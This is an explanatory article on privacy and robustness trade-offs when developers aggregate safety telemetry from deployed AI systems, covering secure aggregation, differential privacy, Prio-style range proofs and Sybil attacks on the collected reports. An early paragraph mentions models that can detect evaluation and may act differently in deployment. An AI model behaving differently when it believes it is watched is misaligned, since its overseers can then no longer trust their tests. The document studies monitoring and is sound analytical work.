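# Privacy and robustness trade-offs in aggregating safety telemetry from deployed AI systems

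## What safety telemetry is, and why privacy and robustness conflict

Safety telemetry is the safety information that deployed AI systems send back to their developer, such as whether a filter stopped an answer, how many requests a model refused, or how risky an automated monitor rated a conversation. Browsers and phones have sent similar usage data for years, but telemetry from AI assistants comes from conversations that people consider private, and some of those people want to mislead the developer. The developer therefore wants a collection method that is both private, meaning it reveals patterns across the population but very little about any one person, and robust, meaning a few false reports don't spoil the result. These goals conflict because protecting privacy usually makes false reports harder to catch, since catching them usually involves exposing more about each person.

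Developers collect safety telemetry because tests before release take place in controlled settings. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives three reasons to keep measuring after release: to confirm that a system works as expected in real use, to track unforeseen outputs, and to find unexpected consequences of using the system in new settings. It also points to models that can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in deployment. The survey drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found that best practices, validated methods and common terms were still "nascent".

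A safety signal is one piece of information about safety from one deployed instance of an AI system. A report is that signal as one instance or user account sends it in one round of collection. The collector is whoever gathers the reports and computes statistics from them, usually the developer.

### What deployed systems report

The simplest signal is a yes/no flag from a classifier, a model that labels whether a conversation falls into a prohibited category. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers that run simultaneously alongside the main conversation, each checking for one type of harm. When a classifier flags something, the system can steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. Users with a pattern of violations can lose their accounts. Instances can also send counts (refusals, errors, classifier flags per week) and scores, such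 as an estimated risk between 0 and 1.

Short descriptions of interactions carry more information. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a language model that sorts transcripts from the Recorder app on Google's Pixel phones into topics. Google receives only noisy totals for each topic. The same setup can be used to answer questions such as whether the user is frustrated. Anthropic uses models to summarize individual interactions, then searches the summaries for account-level problems, such as an influence operation in which no single exchange looks like a violation.

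An alert calls for a decision about one account, but it may contain very little information. Under the scheme in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company sees an alert's category and severity but none of the customer's content.

The amount of privacy possible depends on how a developer uses a signal. A company must identify an account to ban it, but needs only totals to adjust a classifier's threshold or notice that a new model refuses too much. *Clio* (2024), a study of Anthropic's tool for grouping conversations by topic, reports using aggregate data to find safety classifiers that fired too often or too rarely. Both uses happen at a large scale. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company monitors most of its internal and external deployments of frontier models, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45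 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025.

A flag is a judgement that can be wrong. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that automated systems may detect signals of concern without capturing intent, so trained staff review flagged conversations. In the half-year of those 1.45 million bans, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3% of appeals. Most banned users never appealed, so this figure is not the error rate for all bans. The overall error rate is hard to measure. Gauci's *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (2026) reports the NIST survey's finding that reliable ground truth is often unavailable at scale in live systems, and that user feedback tends to be biased or too sparse.

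A corrupted report misstates what happened on the device. Computer scientists call its sender Byzantine, whether the cause is malice, a bug or a compromised phone. A classifier mistake does not corrupt a report. If a classifier fires on a harmless recipe and the phone reports that it fired, the report is correct.

### Who takes part, and what each can do

The mildest threat to privacy is a collector that follows the agreed procedure but tries to infer private information from whatever it sees. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard term "semi-honest" for such a party, and gives the example of an office agent that may read internal pricing but may send a customer only the public quotation. An outside auditor who checks the agent's outgoing message needs to see the user's instructions, the recipient, the content and where the content came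 from. The auditor therefore learns internal costs and customer names even if the check blocks the message.

Sending less detail reduces this exposure but does not eliminate it. *RouteScan* (2026) examined measurements of processor activity, containing no words, taken while a language model read its prompts. The exact prompts could not be reconstructed from the measurements. However, the measurements could be used to rank prompts by how likely they were to be about cancer, with a score of 0.746 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The leak was weak, since the most confident guesses were right only about half the time.

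Users can also send false telemetry, because anyone who controls a device can alter its software and report any value the format permits. Someone who misuses the assistant has a reason to report that no classifier fired, and someone irritated by the safeguards has a reason to report that they fire constantly, hoping the developer will loosen them.

One liar in a large population does little harm if each report counts once, so attackers open many fake accounts, known as Sybils. An attacker needs about 101 of them to make up 1% of a pool with 10,000 honest members. Companies expect this. Anthropic mentions defences against fraudulent account creation, and OpenAI says that when it bans a user it may also ban that user's other accounts and try to stop new ones.

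Fake accounts also threaten privacy when the collector runs them or colludes with some of the users. If the collector learns only the total of ten reports but already knows nine of them, it can subtract those nine to find the tenth. An honest user's privacy therefore depends on how many other honest users are included in the same total, rather than on the number of accounts.

### Privacy and robustness as quantities

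The simplest measure of privacy is the group size m, the number of reports summed together before anyone sees them. It is easy to explain but gives no firm guarantee. The subtraction attack can still expose a report, and a total of zero reveals that every member of the group sent a zero.

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that does not depend on what the collector already knows. Take two data sets, D and D′, that differ only in what one person sent, and let M be the procedure that turns a data set into a published result, with random noise somewhere inside it. M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every set S of possible results,

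Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A small ε means the result would have been nearly as likely whatever that person had sent. The two probabilities differ by a factor of at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and at most 2.72 at ε = 1. Lagzdin and Ramage give ε = 1 for their chart of Recorder topics. If an observer thinks there is a 2% chance that the classifier fired on a particular person's assistant, one result at ε = 1 can raise that estimate to at most 5.3%, even if the observer knows everyone else's report.

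The natural measure of robustness is the largest error that corrupted reports can cause in the published figure when they make up a fraction β of all reports. A rougher measure is the breakdown point, the fraction of corrupted reports at which an attacker can push the figure to any value.

### Five reports, one of them wild

Suppose five assistants report how often a classifier fired in a week: 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The mean is the total divided by the number of reports, 12/5 = 2.4. The median is the middle value in sorted order, which is 2. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, so dropping the 1 and the 4 gives about 2.33. Now suppose one assistant that should have reported 2 reports an absurd value instead.

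| Rule | All five honest | One 2 becomes 1,000 | One 2 becomes 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.4 | 202 | 200,002 |
| Median | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.33 | 3 | 3 |

If values are unlimited, one false report can move the mean any distance, so the mean's breakdown point, the smallest number of false reports that can do this, is one. The median is harder to move because it is the middle report in order, however extreme the others are. If four honest reports are 1, 2, 3 and 4, a false fifth report can only place the median between 2 and 3. Two false reports among five could move it as far as the lowest or highest honest value, and three would control it completely. Rules that resist a minority of false reports in this way are called robust.

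Finding a median requires putting the reports in order, and trimming requires knowing which reports are the extremes. Secure aggregation, the main cryptographic tool for private telemetry, prevents both because it lets the collector learn the sum of many reports but no single report. In the example, the collector learns only that five assistants sent reports totaling 1,010. Five reports of 202 would give the same total, but their median would be 202 instead of 3, so the collector cannot work out the median from the total.

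A collector who expected a total near 12 will see that 1,010 is wrong, but he cannot tell which report to remove, so he has to discard the four honest reports along with the false one. If the liar instead sends 10 where the truth was 2, the total is 20 and the mean is 4, which the collector could mistake for a bad week.

More general cryptographic protocols can compute a median over hidden values, so the conflict is not absolute. But they require much more computation and many more messages between the parties than a sum does. And when the number of reports is odd, the exact median is one of the actual reports (the 3, in this case), though without a name attached.

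### Ten thousand assistants and one bit each

In a more realistic case, 10,000 assistants each send one bit per round, which is 1 if a safety classifier fired and 0 if it did not. The true rate is 2%, or 200 assistants, and 1% of the reports, or 100, are corrupted.

If the corrupted reports are spread at random and all of them say 1, the 9,900 honest assistants contribute about 198 ones and the corrupted ones add 100. The measured rate is 2.98%, almost half as high again as the truth. If all the corrupted reports say 0, the measured rate is 1.98%. In general, with true rate p and a fraction b of the corrupted reports saying 1,

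measured rate = (1 − β)p + βb.

The asymmetry comes from the low true rate. Most corrupted assistants would have sent a 0 anyway, so a false 0 usually changes nothing. False 0s matter more when they come from users whose assistants triggered the classifier, as one would expect if those users have something to hide. If 100 of these users report 0, the measured rate falls to 1% and half the firings go uncounted.

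Collecting more data reduces sampling error, but not the error that a fixed share of corrupted reports can cause. If the 10,000 assistants are a random sample of a larger population, the measured rate has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points. A hundred times as many assistants would reduce that to 0.014 points, but if 1% of reports were still corrupted, they could shift the rate by up to one point.

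The robust rules also do not help when applied directly to bits. The median of 10,000 bits, 98% of them zeros, is 0. A trimmed mean that drops the 100 highest and 100 lowest reports gives 2.02% when the corrupted reports all say 1, close to the true 2%. With no corruption, however, it gives 1.02%, because it cannot distinguish true 1s from false ones and discards 100 true ones. The rate in a group of assistants can be an outlier even though a single bit cannot, but to compare group rates, a collector must see totals over fewer people.

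The one-point limit also assumes that every report is 0 or 1. When the collector cannot see the reports, a modified device might send 1,000 instead, which by itself would raise the measured rate from 2% to 12%.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most measured evidence on this conflict comes from federated learning, in which many devices train one shared model by computing changes to it from their own data and sending in those changes, called training updates. *SafeLM* (2026), for instance, combines encryption with robust aggregation of training updates. The results carry over to safety signals only in part, because a training update is a long list of numbers with plenty for a robust rule to compare, while a one-bit report has almost nothing.

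Browser and phone telemetry is closer in form. Google uses the term "federated analytics" for computing statistics over data that stay on people's devices. According to Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, only aggregated results reach the engineers. Keyboard modelling is a typical application. Unlike most people whose typing is analysed, people who misuse an AI system have a motive to lie about what they do.

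Researchers have published little on AI safety signals. Luo and colleagues protect individual actions of an agent, but they don't compute totals across users, and they assume a trustworthy controller on the user's side, so their work doesn't address users who lie. The closest real case is Google's plan to measure how well SafetyCore, Android's on-device safety service, detects threats. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) explains how the totals would protect users but doesn't measure how false reports would affect the totals.

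## Adding up reports without seeing them

In secure aggregation, each device adds random numbers to its report before sending it. The devices agree on these numbers so that they cancel when the collector adds up the reports. The collector gets the correct total, although each message looks like noise. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents the version that later protocols build on. The protocol was designed for phones that train a shared model and can reach one another only through a server, but it works for any reports that can be added.

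### Masks that cancel

For example, the safety classifiers of three assistants, A, B and C, might fire 3, 0 and 2 times in a week. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, as hours wrap around at 12, so 121 becomes 21 and −26 becomes 74. Each pair of assistants shares a random number from 0 to 99, called a mask, which one adds to its report and the other subtracts. The masks might be 41 for A and B, 77 for A and C, and 15 for B and C.

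| Assistant | True report | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +41, +77 | 21 |
| B | 0 | −41, +15 | 74 |
| C | 2 | −77, −15 | 10 |

The numbers sent add up to 105, which wraps around to 5, the true total. The 21 from A reveals nothing about A's report, because whatever A reported, some masks would have turned it into 21, and all masks are equally likely. Even together, the three messages are equally consistent with every set of reports that adds up to 5. The wrap-around point only has to be larger than any total that honest reports could produce.

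Each pair of phones must agree on masks through a server that must not learn them. Each phone creates a secret key and a matching public key, and the server passes the public keys around. Diffie–Hellman key agreement, a standard cryptographic method, combines a phone's own secret key with the other phone's public key. Both phones get the same number, which the server cannot compute. They use this number to seed a random number generator, so a short seed can produce masks for a report of any length.

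### When a phone drops out

Suppose C's phone loses its connection after agreeing on masks but before sending its number. The collector has 21 + 74 = 95, although A's and B's numbers totaled 3 before masking. The extra 92 is the sum of the two masks, 77 and 15, that C's number would have cancelled.

A and B could each send the collector the mask they shared with C. But B might drop out before sending its mask, which would leave more masks to repair and require another round of messages. In the worst case there could be as many rounds as phones.

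Bonawitz and colleagues instead have each phone prepare for the possibility that it will drop out. Before sending its report, each phone splits its secret key into shares and sends one to every other phone, encrypted so that the server relaying the shares cannot read them. The splitting method, Shamir secret sharing, lets any t shares rebuild the key, while t − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. For t = 2, the key is the height at which a random straight line crosses the vertical axis, and the shares are other points on the line. If the key is 7 and the slope is 4, phones 1, 2 and 3 receive the line's heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the key, but lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Larger values of t use curves instead of lines.

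When C disappears, the collector asks the remaining phones for their shares of C's key, recomputes the masks 77 and 15, and subtracts them, which gives the correct total of 3.

This repair creates a new danger, because C may only have been slow. If C's number, 10, arrives after the collector has recomputed the masks, the collector can add them back: 10 + 77 + 15 = 102, which wraps around to 2, C's actual report. A dishonest collector could do the same by falsely claiming that C had dropped out. To prevent this, each phone adds a second mask of its own and splits that mask's seed into shares as well. If C's second mask is 30, C sends 40 instead of 10, and removing the pairwise masks yields only 32. The other phones release shares of a phone's key if it dropped out, or shares of its second mask's seed if it finished. An honest phone never releases both for the same participant.

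A collector could try to get both kinds of share for C by telling half the honest phones that C had dropped out and the other half that it had finished. Phones colluding with the collector would hand over both. With n phones, c of them colluding, this yields at most (n − c)/2 + c = (n + c)/2 shares of each kind, so the threshold t must be higher than that. With 1,000 phones and 333 colluders, t has to be 667, and any total the collector learns includes at least 334 honest phones. If the collector might cheat, the protocol also adds a round in which the phones sign the list of survivors, so the collector cannot show different lists to different phones.

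These measures don't protect a phone whose partners are all fake. A collector that impersonates every other participant receives all the shares of the phone's key and second mask, so it can read the phone's report. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore assume that a trusted third party ties signing keys to real participants. A developer that issues its own user accounts would need someone else to verify that they belong to real users.

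### The cost of several rounds

The basic protocol has four rounds, in which the phones publish keys, exchange shares, send their masked reports and release the shares the collector needs. The signed list of survivors adds a fifth round. Phones must stay connected through all five, but people switch them off, lose their signal or run out of battery.

Dropouts also slow the server down. Bonawitz and colleagues simulated 1,000 phones that each sent a list of 100,000 numbers. The server needed about 5 seconds of computing when every phone finished, but almost 7 minutes when 30% dropped out at the worst moment, because it had to recompute the masks between each missing phone and each remaining phone.

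Safety flags are much shorter than these lists, so masking them adds almost no data, but the keys and shares take up as much room as before. The 2017 paper's formula for communication, with 256-bit keys and shares, implies that each of 1,000 phones would send and receive about 224 kilobytes to contribute one number. In the paper's main examples, the protocol transmits less than twice as much data as sending it openly would, but this low overhead applies to long training updates, not to telemetry.

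Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, in *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, later reduced the overhead per phone so that it grows only slowly with the number of participants. Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Secure Federated Learning with Byzantine aggregators*, explain that the saving comes from pairing each phone with a small number of others instead of with all of them. They also point out that, even with this lower overhead, slow devices may miss the deadline round after round, so fast ones dominate the result. For safety telemetry this could bias the measured rate, for instance if a classifier misfires more often on old phones and those phones also drop out more often.

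Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but Gascón and Raykova write that requiring phones to stay online through several rounds limited how widely it could be used.

### One message and a small committee

In newer protocols, a phone can send one message and then disconnect. *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) describes a protocol in which each phone sends one message per total and a single server adds up the reports. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2024), from Apple, proposes splitting each report between two servers that do not collude. This also requires only one message from each phone, but users must trust that the servers are independent.

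A single collector can do this with a form of encryption in which both the messages and the keys add up. In a toy version with the same three reports, again wrapping around at 100, each assistant picks a random key without consulting the others and adds it to its report. With keys of 58, 86 and 29, the assistants send 61, 86 and 31, which add up to 178 and wrap around to 78. The keys add up to 173, which wraps around to 73. Anyone who knows the sum of the keys can subtract 73 from 78 to get the total of 5, but cannot use that sum to decrypt any single message.

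A small committee supplies the sum of the keys. In *Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation via Code-Based Homomorphic Encryption* (2026), the committee is a subset of the users. Each phone splits its key into shares, encrypts one for each committee member and sends them through the server. Each member adds up the shares it receives, one from every phone, and passes on only the sum. Shamir shares can be added because the sum of several lines is another line, which crosses the axis at the sum of the heights where the original lines cross it. The summed shares therefore give the sum of the keys without anyone reconstructing an individual key.

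If a phone drops out under pairwise masking, its partners' messages need repair. Here each phone's message is independent of the others, so a phone that never sends one is left out of the total, and nothing needs repair. The committee has to stay available instead, but it is small and needs only enough of its members to respond.

Real schemes replace the toy encryption with something stronger. In a typical lattice scheme, the kind Google uses, phone j has a secret key s_j and turns its report m_j into

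y_j = A·s_j + e_j + Δ·m_j (mod q).

Here A is a public table of random numbers, e_j is a small random error, and Δ is a scaling factor that makes the report large compared with the error. Without the error, anyone with enough of these equations could solve them for the key. With it, nobody knows an efficient way to do so. Adding the messages from all phones gives

Σy_j = A·(Σs_j) + Σe_j + Δ·(Σm_j) (mod q),

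which has the same form as a single message. It encrypts the total report under the total key. Whoever has the total key can subtract the first term, divide by Δ and round away the accumulated errors.

### Google's design of May 2026

In the design that Gascón and Raykova announced, each phone encrypts its report in this way and sends it in one message. The server adds the encrypted reports into one encrypted total, which it cannot decrypt.

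Small committees of phones hold what Gascón and Raykova call hints, which help unlock the total. Several phones share each decryption key, so no phone can decrypt anything alone. A phone serves on a committee only occasionally, when it is available. The total already contains random noise for differential privacy when it is unlocked, so the collector does not see the exact figure.

The server does all its work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The TEE can also prove to outsiders which program it is running (attestation). The hardware computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the firmware and software inside, which outsiders can compare with the fingerprint of published source code. Google Research had already released the server code for its confidential federated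 analytics system, which the new protocol fits into.

A TEE by itself could add up the reports without special encryption. It would decrypt them in its isolated memory, compute the total and release only that. Google already uses TEEs to compute private totals for the Recorder app. But users then depend on the isolation, and researchers regularly find side channels, which are ways to infer from outside what a program is processing. An attacker who cannot read the protected memory may still be able to time the program or observe which parts of memory it uses. Gascón and Raykova cite two recent examples, SNPeek and TDXray, and expect researchers to find more.

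In the new design, an attacker who breaks into the TEE finds encrypted reports and would also have to corrupt enough committee members to decrypt them. The TEE also helps the committee members, who want to know, before they help unlock a total, that the server has added up thousands of reports and not just one. Attestation can show them that the server is running the published program, which anyone can read to see what it adds. But attestation does not cover the phone. The cryptographic guarantee begins once a report has been encrypted, and for Google's own services, Google also writes the software that encrypts it.

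Gascón and Raykova's description closely resembles Willow, a one-message protocol from 2025. Both also co-wrote *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an improvement to it. In Willow, the committee itself checks that the server has added the reports correctly. This work grows in proportion to the number of clients, the phones that send reports, so it is a heavy burden if the committee also consists of phones and there are millions of clients. In WillowFold, the server produces a short proof that it added the reports correctly. With 8 million clients, the proof was smaller than 60 kilobytes and took less than a second to check. The server also stores 4 bytes per client instead of 1.5 kilobytes, which reduces the total from 12 gigabytes to 32 megabytes.

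Hafezi and colleagues also found that Willow's security proof is missing a condition. Without it, the security proof does not rule out correlated ciphertexts, where an attacker turns someone else's encrypted report into a related one without being able to read it. If an attacker could submit 50 disguised copies of one person's report, that report would count 51 times and would be much easier to detect in the total. Willow relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data, and Hafezi and colleagues showed that a stronger type of zero-knowledge proof rules out this attack. Their finding is not evidence that anyone has attacked a real system.

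### Measuring SafetyCore

Google plans to use its design for SafetyCore, which classifies content on the phone when an app requests it. To improve these classifiers, engineers need to know how many threats they catch, but the content that triggers them is what users would least want to send to Google. Gascón and Raykova say the totals will let engineers measure the "true positive" rate across many phones and adjust the classifiers' thresholds.

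The true-positive rate is the share of real threats that a classifier catches. A collector can compute it from totals alone if each phone sends two counts, one for threats caught and one for threats missed. If the totals are 900 caught and 300 missed, the rate is 900/1,200 = 75%. Counting misses is harder, because the phone needs some source other than the classifier to identify them. Gascón and Raykova do not explain what that source will be. If it is users who report bad content that got through, the calculated rate will be too high whenever misses go unreported.

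The plan is also slightly at odds with what Google has told users. An undated help page, Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, promises that classification happens only on the device and that the results are not shared with Google. The May announcement promises only that user content stays on the device, and says that SafetyCore will contribute metadata about how well its tools work. The two statements may be compatible in spirit, since Google could not read any one phone's contribution, but a noisy total of classifier results still reveals something about those results. The announcement contains no measurements from SafetyCore, so it is not yet known whether the totals are accurate enough to improve a classifier.

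### What a total can still give away

Secure aggregation offers no protection if the total itself is revealing. A collector that knows none of the other reports can still carry out the subtraction attack if it gets two exact totals, one for 1,000 phones and one for the same reports with one phone left out. Neither total would expose that phone's report on its own. A system therefore has to limit how often it reuses a report, add noise, or do both.

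An attacker may also try to learn only whether a person's data went into a total, an attack called membership inference. This matters when belonging to the group is itself sensitive, as with a total over users whose conversations a monitor flagged for signs of self-harm. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), a medical study, notes that hiding the intermediate messages does not by itself limit what the published result reveals about a donor. The study measures this leak by testing how closely each donor's data fit the published pattern. A pattern usually fits the data it came from slightly better than other data, so an attacker can guess that the people whose data fit best took part.

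The risk depends heavily on how much each report contains. Suppose an attacker has a copy of someone's report, knows the population averages, and tests whether the report was included by checking if the total leans towards its values. With 10,000 one-bit flags and a true rate of 2%, chance alone moves the total by about 14, while one report moves it by at most 1, so the attacker learns almost nothing. But if each report contains many numbers, the small shifts in each add up. With n reports of d independent numbers each, including the person's report shifts the test result by about √(d/n) standard deviations. Among 10,000 reports, that is 0.01 for a single flag and 10 for a training update with a million numbers, which would make the attacker almost certain that the report was included.

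This helps explain why most of the alarming results come from federated learning. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) reports that an observer who follows the protocol and sees only the totals can often still link confidential information to a particular client. A one-bit safety flag is much safer in a single large total, but a weekly report with many counters is somewhat closer to the federated-learning case.

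*FPLIER* (2026), a system for analysing biological data held at several institutions, does not add noise. It treats secure aggregation and differential privacy as complementary, but uses only secure aggregation and looks for settings in which attacks fail in practice. This approach can show that known attacks fail, but differential privacy also limits attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which is a good reason for Google to build noise into its totals.

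### False reports inside a correct total

The masks hide a false report as well as they hide an honest one. In the example with A, B and C, suppose B modifies its software and reports 97 instead of 0. After masking, B sends 71 where it would have sent 74, and both look random. The three messages now add up to 102, which wraps around to 2. Because 97 acts as −3 in this arithmetic, B has cancelled all three of A's firings, which no honest report could do. A total of 2 is plausible, so the collector has no reason to suspect anything.

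Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not check what users send, and that even a modest lie, such as doubling the true value, is hard to detect. A malicious user can also send malformed messages that make the protocol fail, leaving the collector with no total. Identifying that user often takes several more rounds.

Attestation does not solve this problem either, because it proves only that the server added the reports correctly, not that the reports were true. A phone could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its hidden number lies within an allowed range. In 2017, however, even one such proof would have required more computing resources than the entire aggregation protocol, and Bonawitz and colleagues left the problem for future work.

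## Checking reports that stay hidden

The cryptographers Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh made range proofs efficient by dividing the collector's work between servers run by separate organizations, in the same year that Bonawitz and colleagues set such proofs aside as impractical. In their system, Prio, each phone splits its report into random-looking shares, one for each server, and adds a short proof that the shares add up to a permitted value. No single server can read the report, but together the servers can reject one that is out of range.

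### Proving that a hidden number is 0 or 1

Suppose a classifier on a phone fired, so the report is 1. There are two servers, A and B, and all arithmetic wraps around at 101. The phone picks a random number, 38, as A's share and sends 64 to B, because 38 + 64 = 102, which wraps around to 1. Each share on its own is a random number.

The proof uses the fact that 0 and 1 are the only numbers equal to their own squares. This holds because the arithmetic wraps around at 101, which is prime. If it wrapped around at 100, 25² = 625 would become 25, and a false report of 25 would pass. Each server can add its shares or multiply them by a public number on its own, but to square the report the servers would have to combine their shares. The phone therefore squares the report, and the servers check the result.

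In a simplified version of the proof, the phone picks a random number, here 7, and takes the straight line that equals 7 at t = 0 and the report, here 1, at t = 1. The line is 7 − 6t, and its square is the curve 49 − 84t + 36t². The phone splits the 7 and the curve's three coefficients into shares, just as it split the report. After the servers receive all their shares, they choose a random point that the phone could not predict, here t = 5. Each server computes its shares of the last three rows below, and the servers exchange the results.

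| Quantity | Value | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 1 | 38 | 64 |
| Line at 0 | 7 | 90 | 18 |
| Line at 5 | 78 | 32 | 46 |
| Curve at 5 | 24 | 76 | 49 |
| Curve at 1, minus the report | 0 | 17 | 84 |

The 0 in the last row means that the curve's height at 1, which should be the square of the report, equals the report. The servers also need to know that the curve is the square of the line. At the point they chose it is, because 78² = 6,084, which wraps around to 24. They learn nothing about the report from this, because a report of 0 with a random number of 31 would also have put the line at 78.

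A phone that reports 50 has to give its curve a height of 50 at 1, but the line's square has a height of 76 there (the remainder when 2,500 is divided by 101). The two curves therefore differ, and two different quadratic curves meet at no more than two points. The servers pick one of 100 points at random, leaving out 1 because it would expose the report, so the false curve passes at most 2% of the time. With a prime near 2^64 instead of 101, the chance is about one in 10^19.

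Larger values take more bits. A count from 0 to 7 needs three, worth 4, 2 and 1, and the phone proves that each bit is 0 or 1. Each server then adds up its shares of all the reports that passed, and the two sums together give the total. Assistant B's report of 97, which cancelled A's three firings in the earlier example, would fail this check.

### A standard and its main operator

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, is standardizing this design. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) specifies how phones upload shares to two servers and how the collector obtains the total. Neither server sees an individual report as long as at least one of them follows the protocol. A companion draft, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), defines the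 proofs. Its Prio3 family covers counts, sums, lists of numbers and histograms.

The protocol is usable but unfinished. The working group had planned to submit it for approval in December 2023. Draft 20, dated 21 October 2026, has the group's consensus, but the IETF's tracker still lists it as needing a revision to settle an issue from the group's final review.

The main operator is the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), whose Divvi Up service runs one of the two servers while the customer runs the other. *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026) reports that Divvi Up has processed over 4.5 billion reports in more than three years, with peaks above 450 million in a week. Splitting a report takes a phone less than a millisecond. The only customer it names is Mozilla, whose Firefox browser uses the service for data that might otherwise reveal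 which websites a person visits. These are the operator's own figures, and they don't include the number of reports that failed the check.

Jones and Geoghegan consider cryptography a smaller obstacle than finding an independent organization to run the second server. An AI developer that ran both servers could combine the shares and read every report.

The total is also only reliable if the servers follow the protocol. Su, Bangalore and colleagues point out in *SCIF* that in Prio and its successors, a cheating server cannot read reports but can defeat the validity check or halt the protocol. In Prio, all the data is lost if one server crashes. A developer normally has little reason to corrupt its own statistics, but it might have a reason if it publishes them as evidence that its product is safe. SCIF tolerates cheating by fewer than a third of the servers, so it needs at least four servers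 to tolerate one that cheats. In a test with 500 clients sending 10,000 numbers each, computation took under 10 seconds on each client and under 40 seconds on the server.

### What the checks cost

In Prio, the second server must process a share of every report, so its costs grow with the developer's user base. In *Heli*, Lehmkuhl, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues see this as one reason few companies use private telemetry. Divvi Up, the only organization they know of that offers a second server, charges for it and negotiates with each customer.

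Heli shifts nearly all the work to the developer. Each phone contacts the second server once to get an encryption key. After that, it sends encrypted reports only to the developer's server, which adds them up. The second server decrypts the total. The design resembles the one-message protocols in which a committee holds the keys, except that the committee has only one member.

Lehmkuhl and colleagues calculated the cost of using Heli to add up 32 yes/no values from each of ten million phones, with 10% of the phones offline. The developer's server used $1.13 of cloud computing and the second server used 0.000025 cents. In Prio and in Whisper, a later two-server system, each server would cost between 3 and 15.5 cents. Heli's developer pays more because Prio's proofs, which need little computation, don't work in this arrangement, but the cost is still about a hundred-thousandth of a cent per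 phone.

Heli lets a dishonest developer leave out some phones without detection. The servers must agree on how many missing phones to tolerate, and the developer can leave out up to that many. If they tolerate 10%, it could drop a million phones of its choice. It cannot read the phones' reports, but it knows which phones sent them, so it could leave out those from a country where it expects the classifier to misfire.

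A developer without a partner needs a single-server scheme. In *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a sample of the users helps decrypt the total, and every user proves that the numbers in their report obey two limits. One limit caps each number. The other caps the report's length as a vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Suppose a weekly report contains 100 counters, each capped at 10. A report with every counter at 10 has a length of 100. A length limit of 20 allows at most four counters to reach 10.

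Some earlier schemes stop as soon as they detect a bad report, so one dishonest user can block every total. Armadillo removes the bad report and continues. It needs three rounds of messages, while the best earlier scheme with the same guarantee, ACORN-robust, needs more than ten for 1,000 users. Ma and colleagues measured running times up to seven times shorter. They assume that the server follows the protocol and that corrupted and disconnected users together make up less than a third of all users.

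### A lie within the permitted range

Draft 16 of the IETF protocol renamed the property that these checks provide from "robustness" to "verifiability". The new word is more accurate because the servers can verify that a report is 0 or 1, but not whether the classifier fired. Ma and colleagues' definition of success has the same exception, since it allows malicious users to misreport their data within the legitimate range.

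Range checks limit the damage. If every report lies between 0 and B and a share β of them is corrupted, the corrupted reports can move the mean by at most βB. For one-bit reports with β = 1%, this restores the limit of one percentage point, and a phone that would have sent 1,000 can add only one false firing.

With counts, the developer has to choose the limit B, and a low limit understates high honest counts. Suppose 10,000 assistants report how many times the classifier fired each week, the honest average is 0.5, and 100 reports are corrupted. The corrupted reports can raise the measured average to about 1.5, three times the true value, if B is 100, but only to about 0.55 if B is 5. With B at 5, however, an honest assistant whose classifier fired 40 times must report 5, so the data understate the problem for the people for whom the classifier works worst.

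Once each report has a limited effect, an attacker who wants more influence needs more reports. With 10,000 honest assistants and a true rate of 2%, F fake accounts that all send 1 produce a measured rate of

(200 + F)/(10,000 + F).

An attacker needs 104 fake accounts to raise the rate from 2% to 3%, but 10,000 to lower it to 1%, because each fake 0 only dilutes the honest reports. The number needed grows in proportion to the number of honest assistants, so with ten million of them, raising the rate to 3% would take about 103,000 fake accounts.

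An attacker who wants the rate to look low does better by recruiting 100 people whose classifiers fire and having them report 0. Defences against fake accounts don't stop them because they are real users.

### Making fake accounts expensive

Range proofs work the same way for a real user and a fake one, so a system needs a separate rule for who may send reports. Geoghegan and colleagues put Sybil attacks first among the protocol's security considerations. Lehmkuhl and colleagues require the two servers to agree in advance on whom to admit. They suggest, for example, using Apple's identity system to admit only genuine iPhones.

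In device attestation, a chip in the phone signs a statement that the device is genuine, and often also that the app is unmodified, using a key that the manufacturer has certified. An attacker who needs 104 fake reports then needs 104 phones or a way to break the chip. If the second server also checks the statements, the developer cannot surround one user with invented accounts, because those accounts have no certified chip to sign for them.

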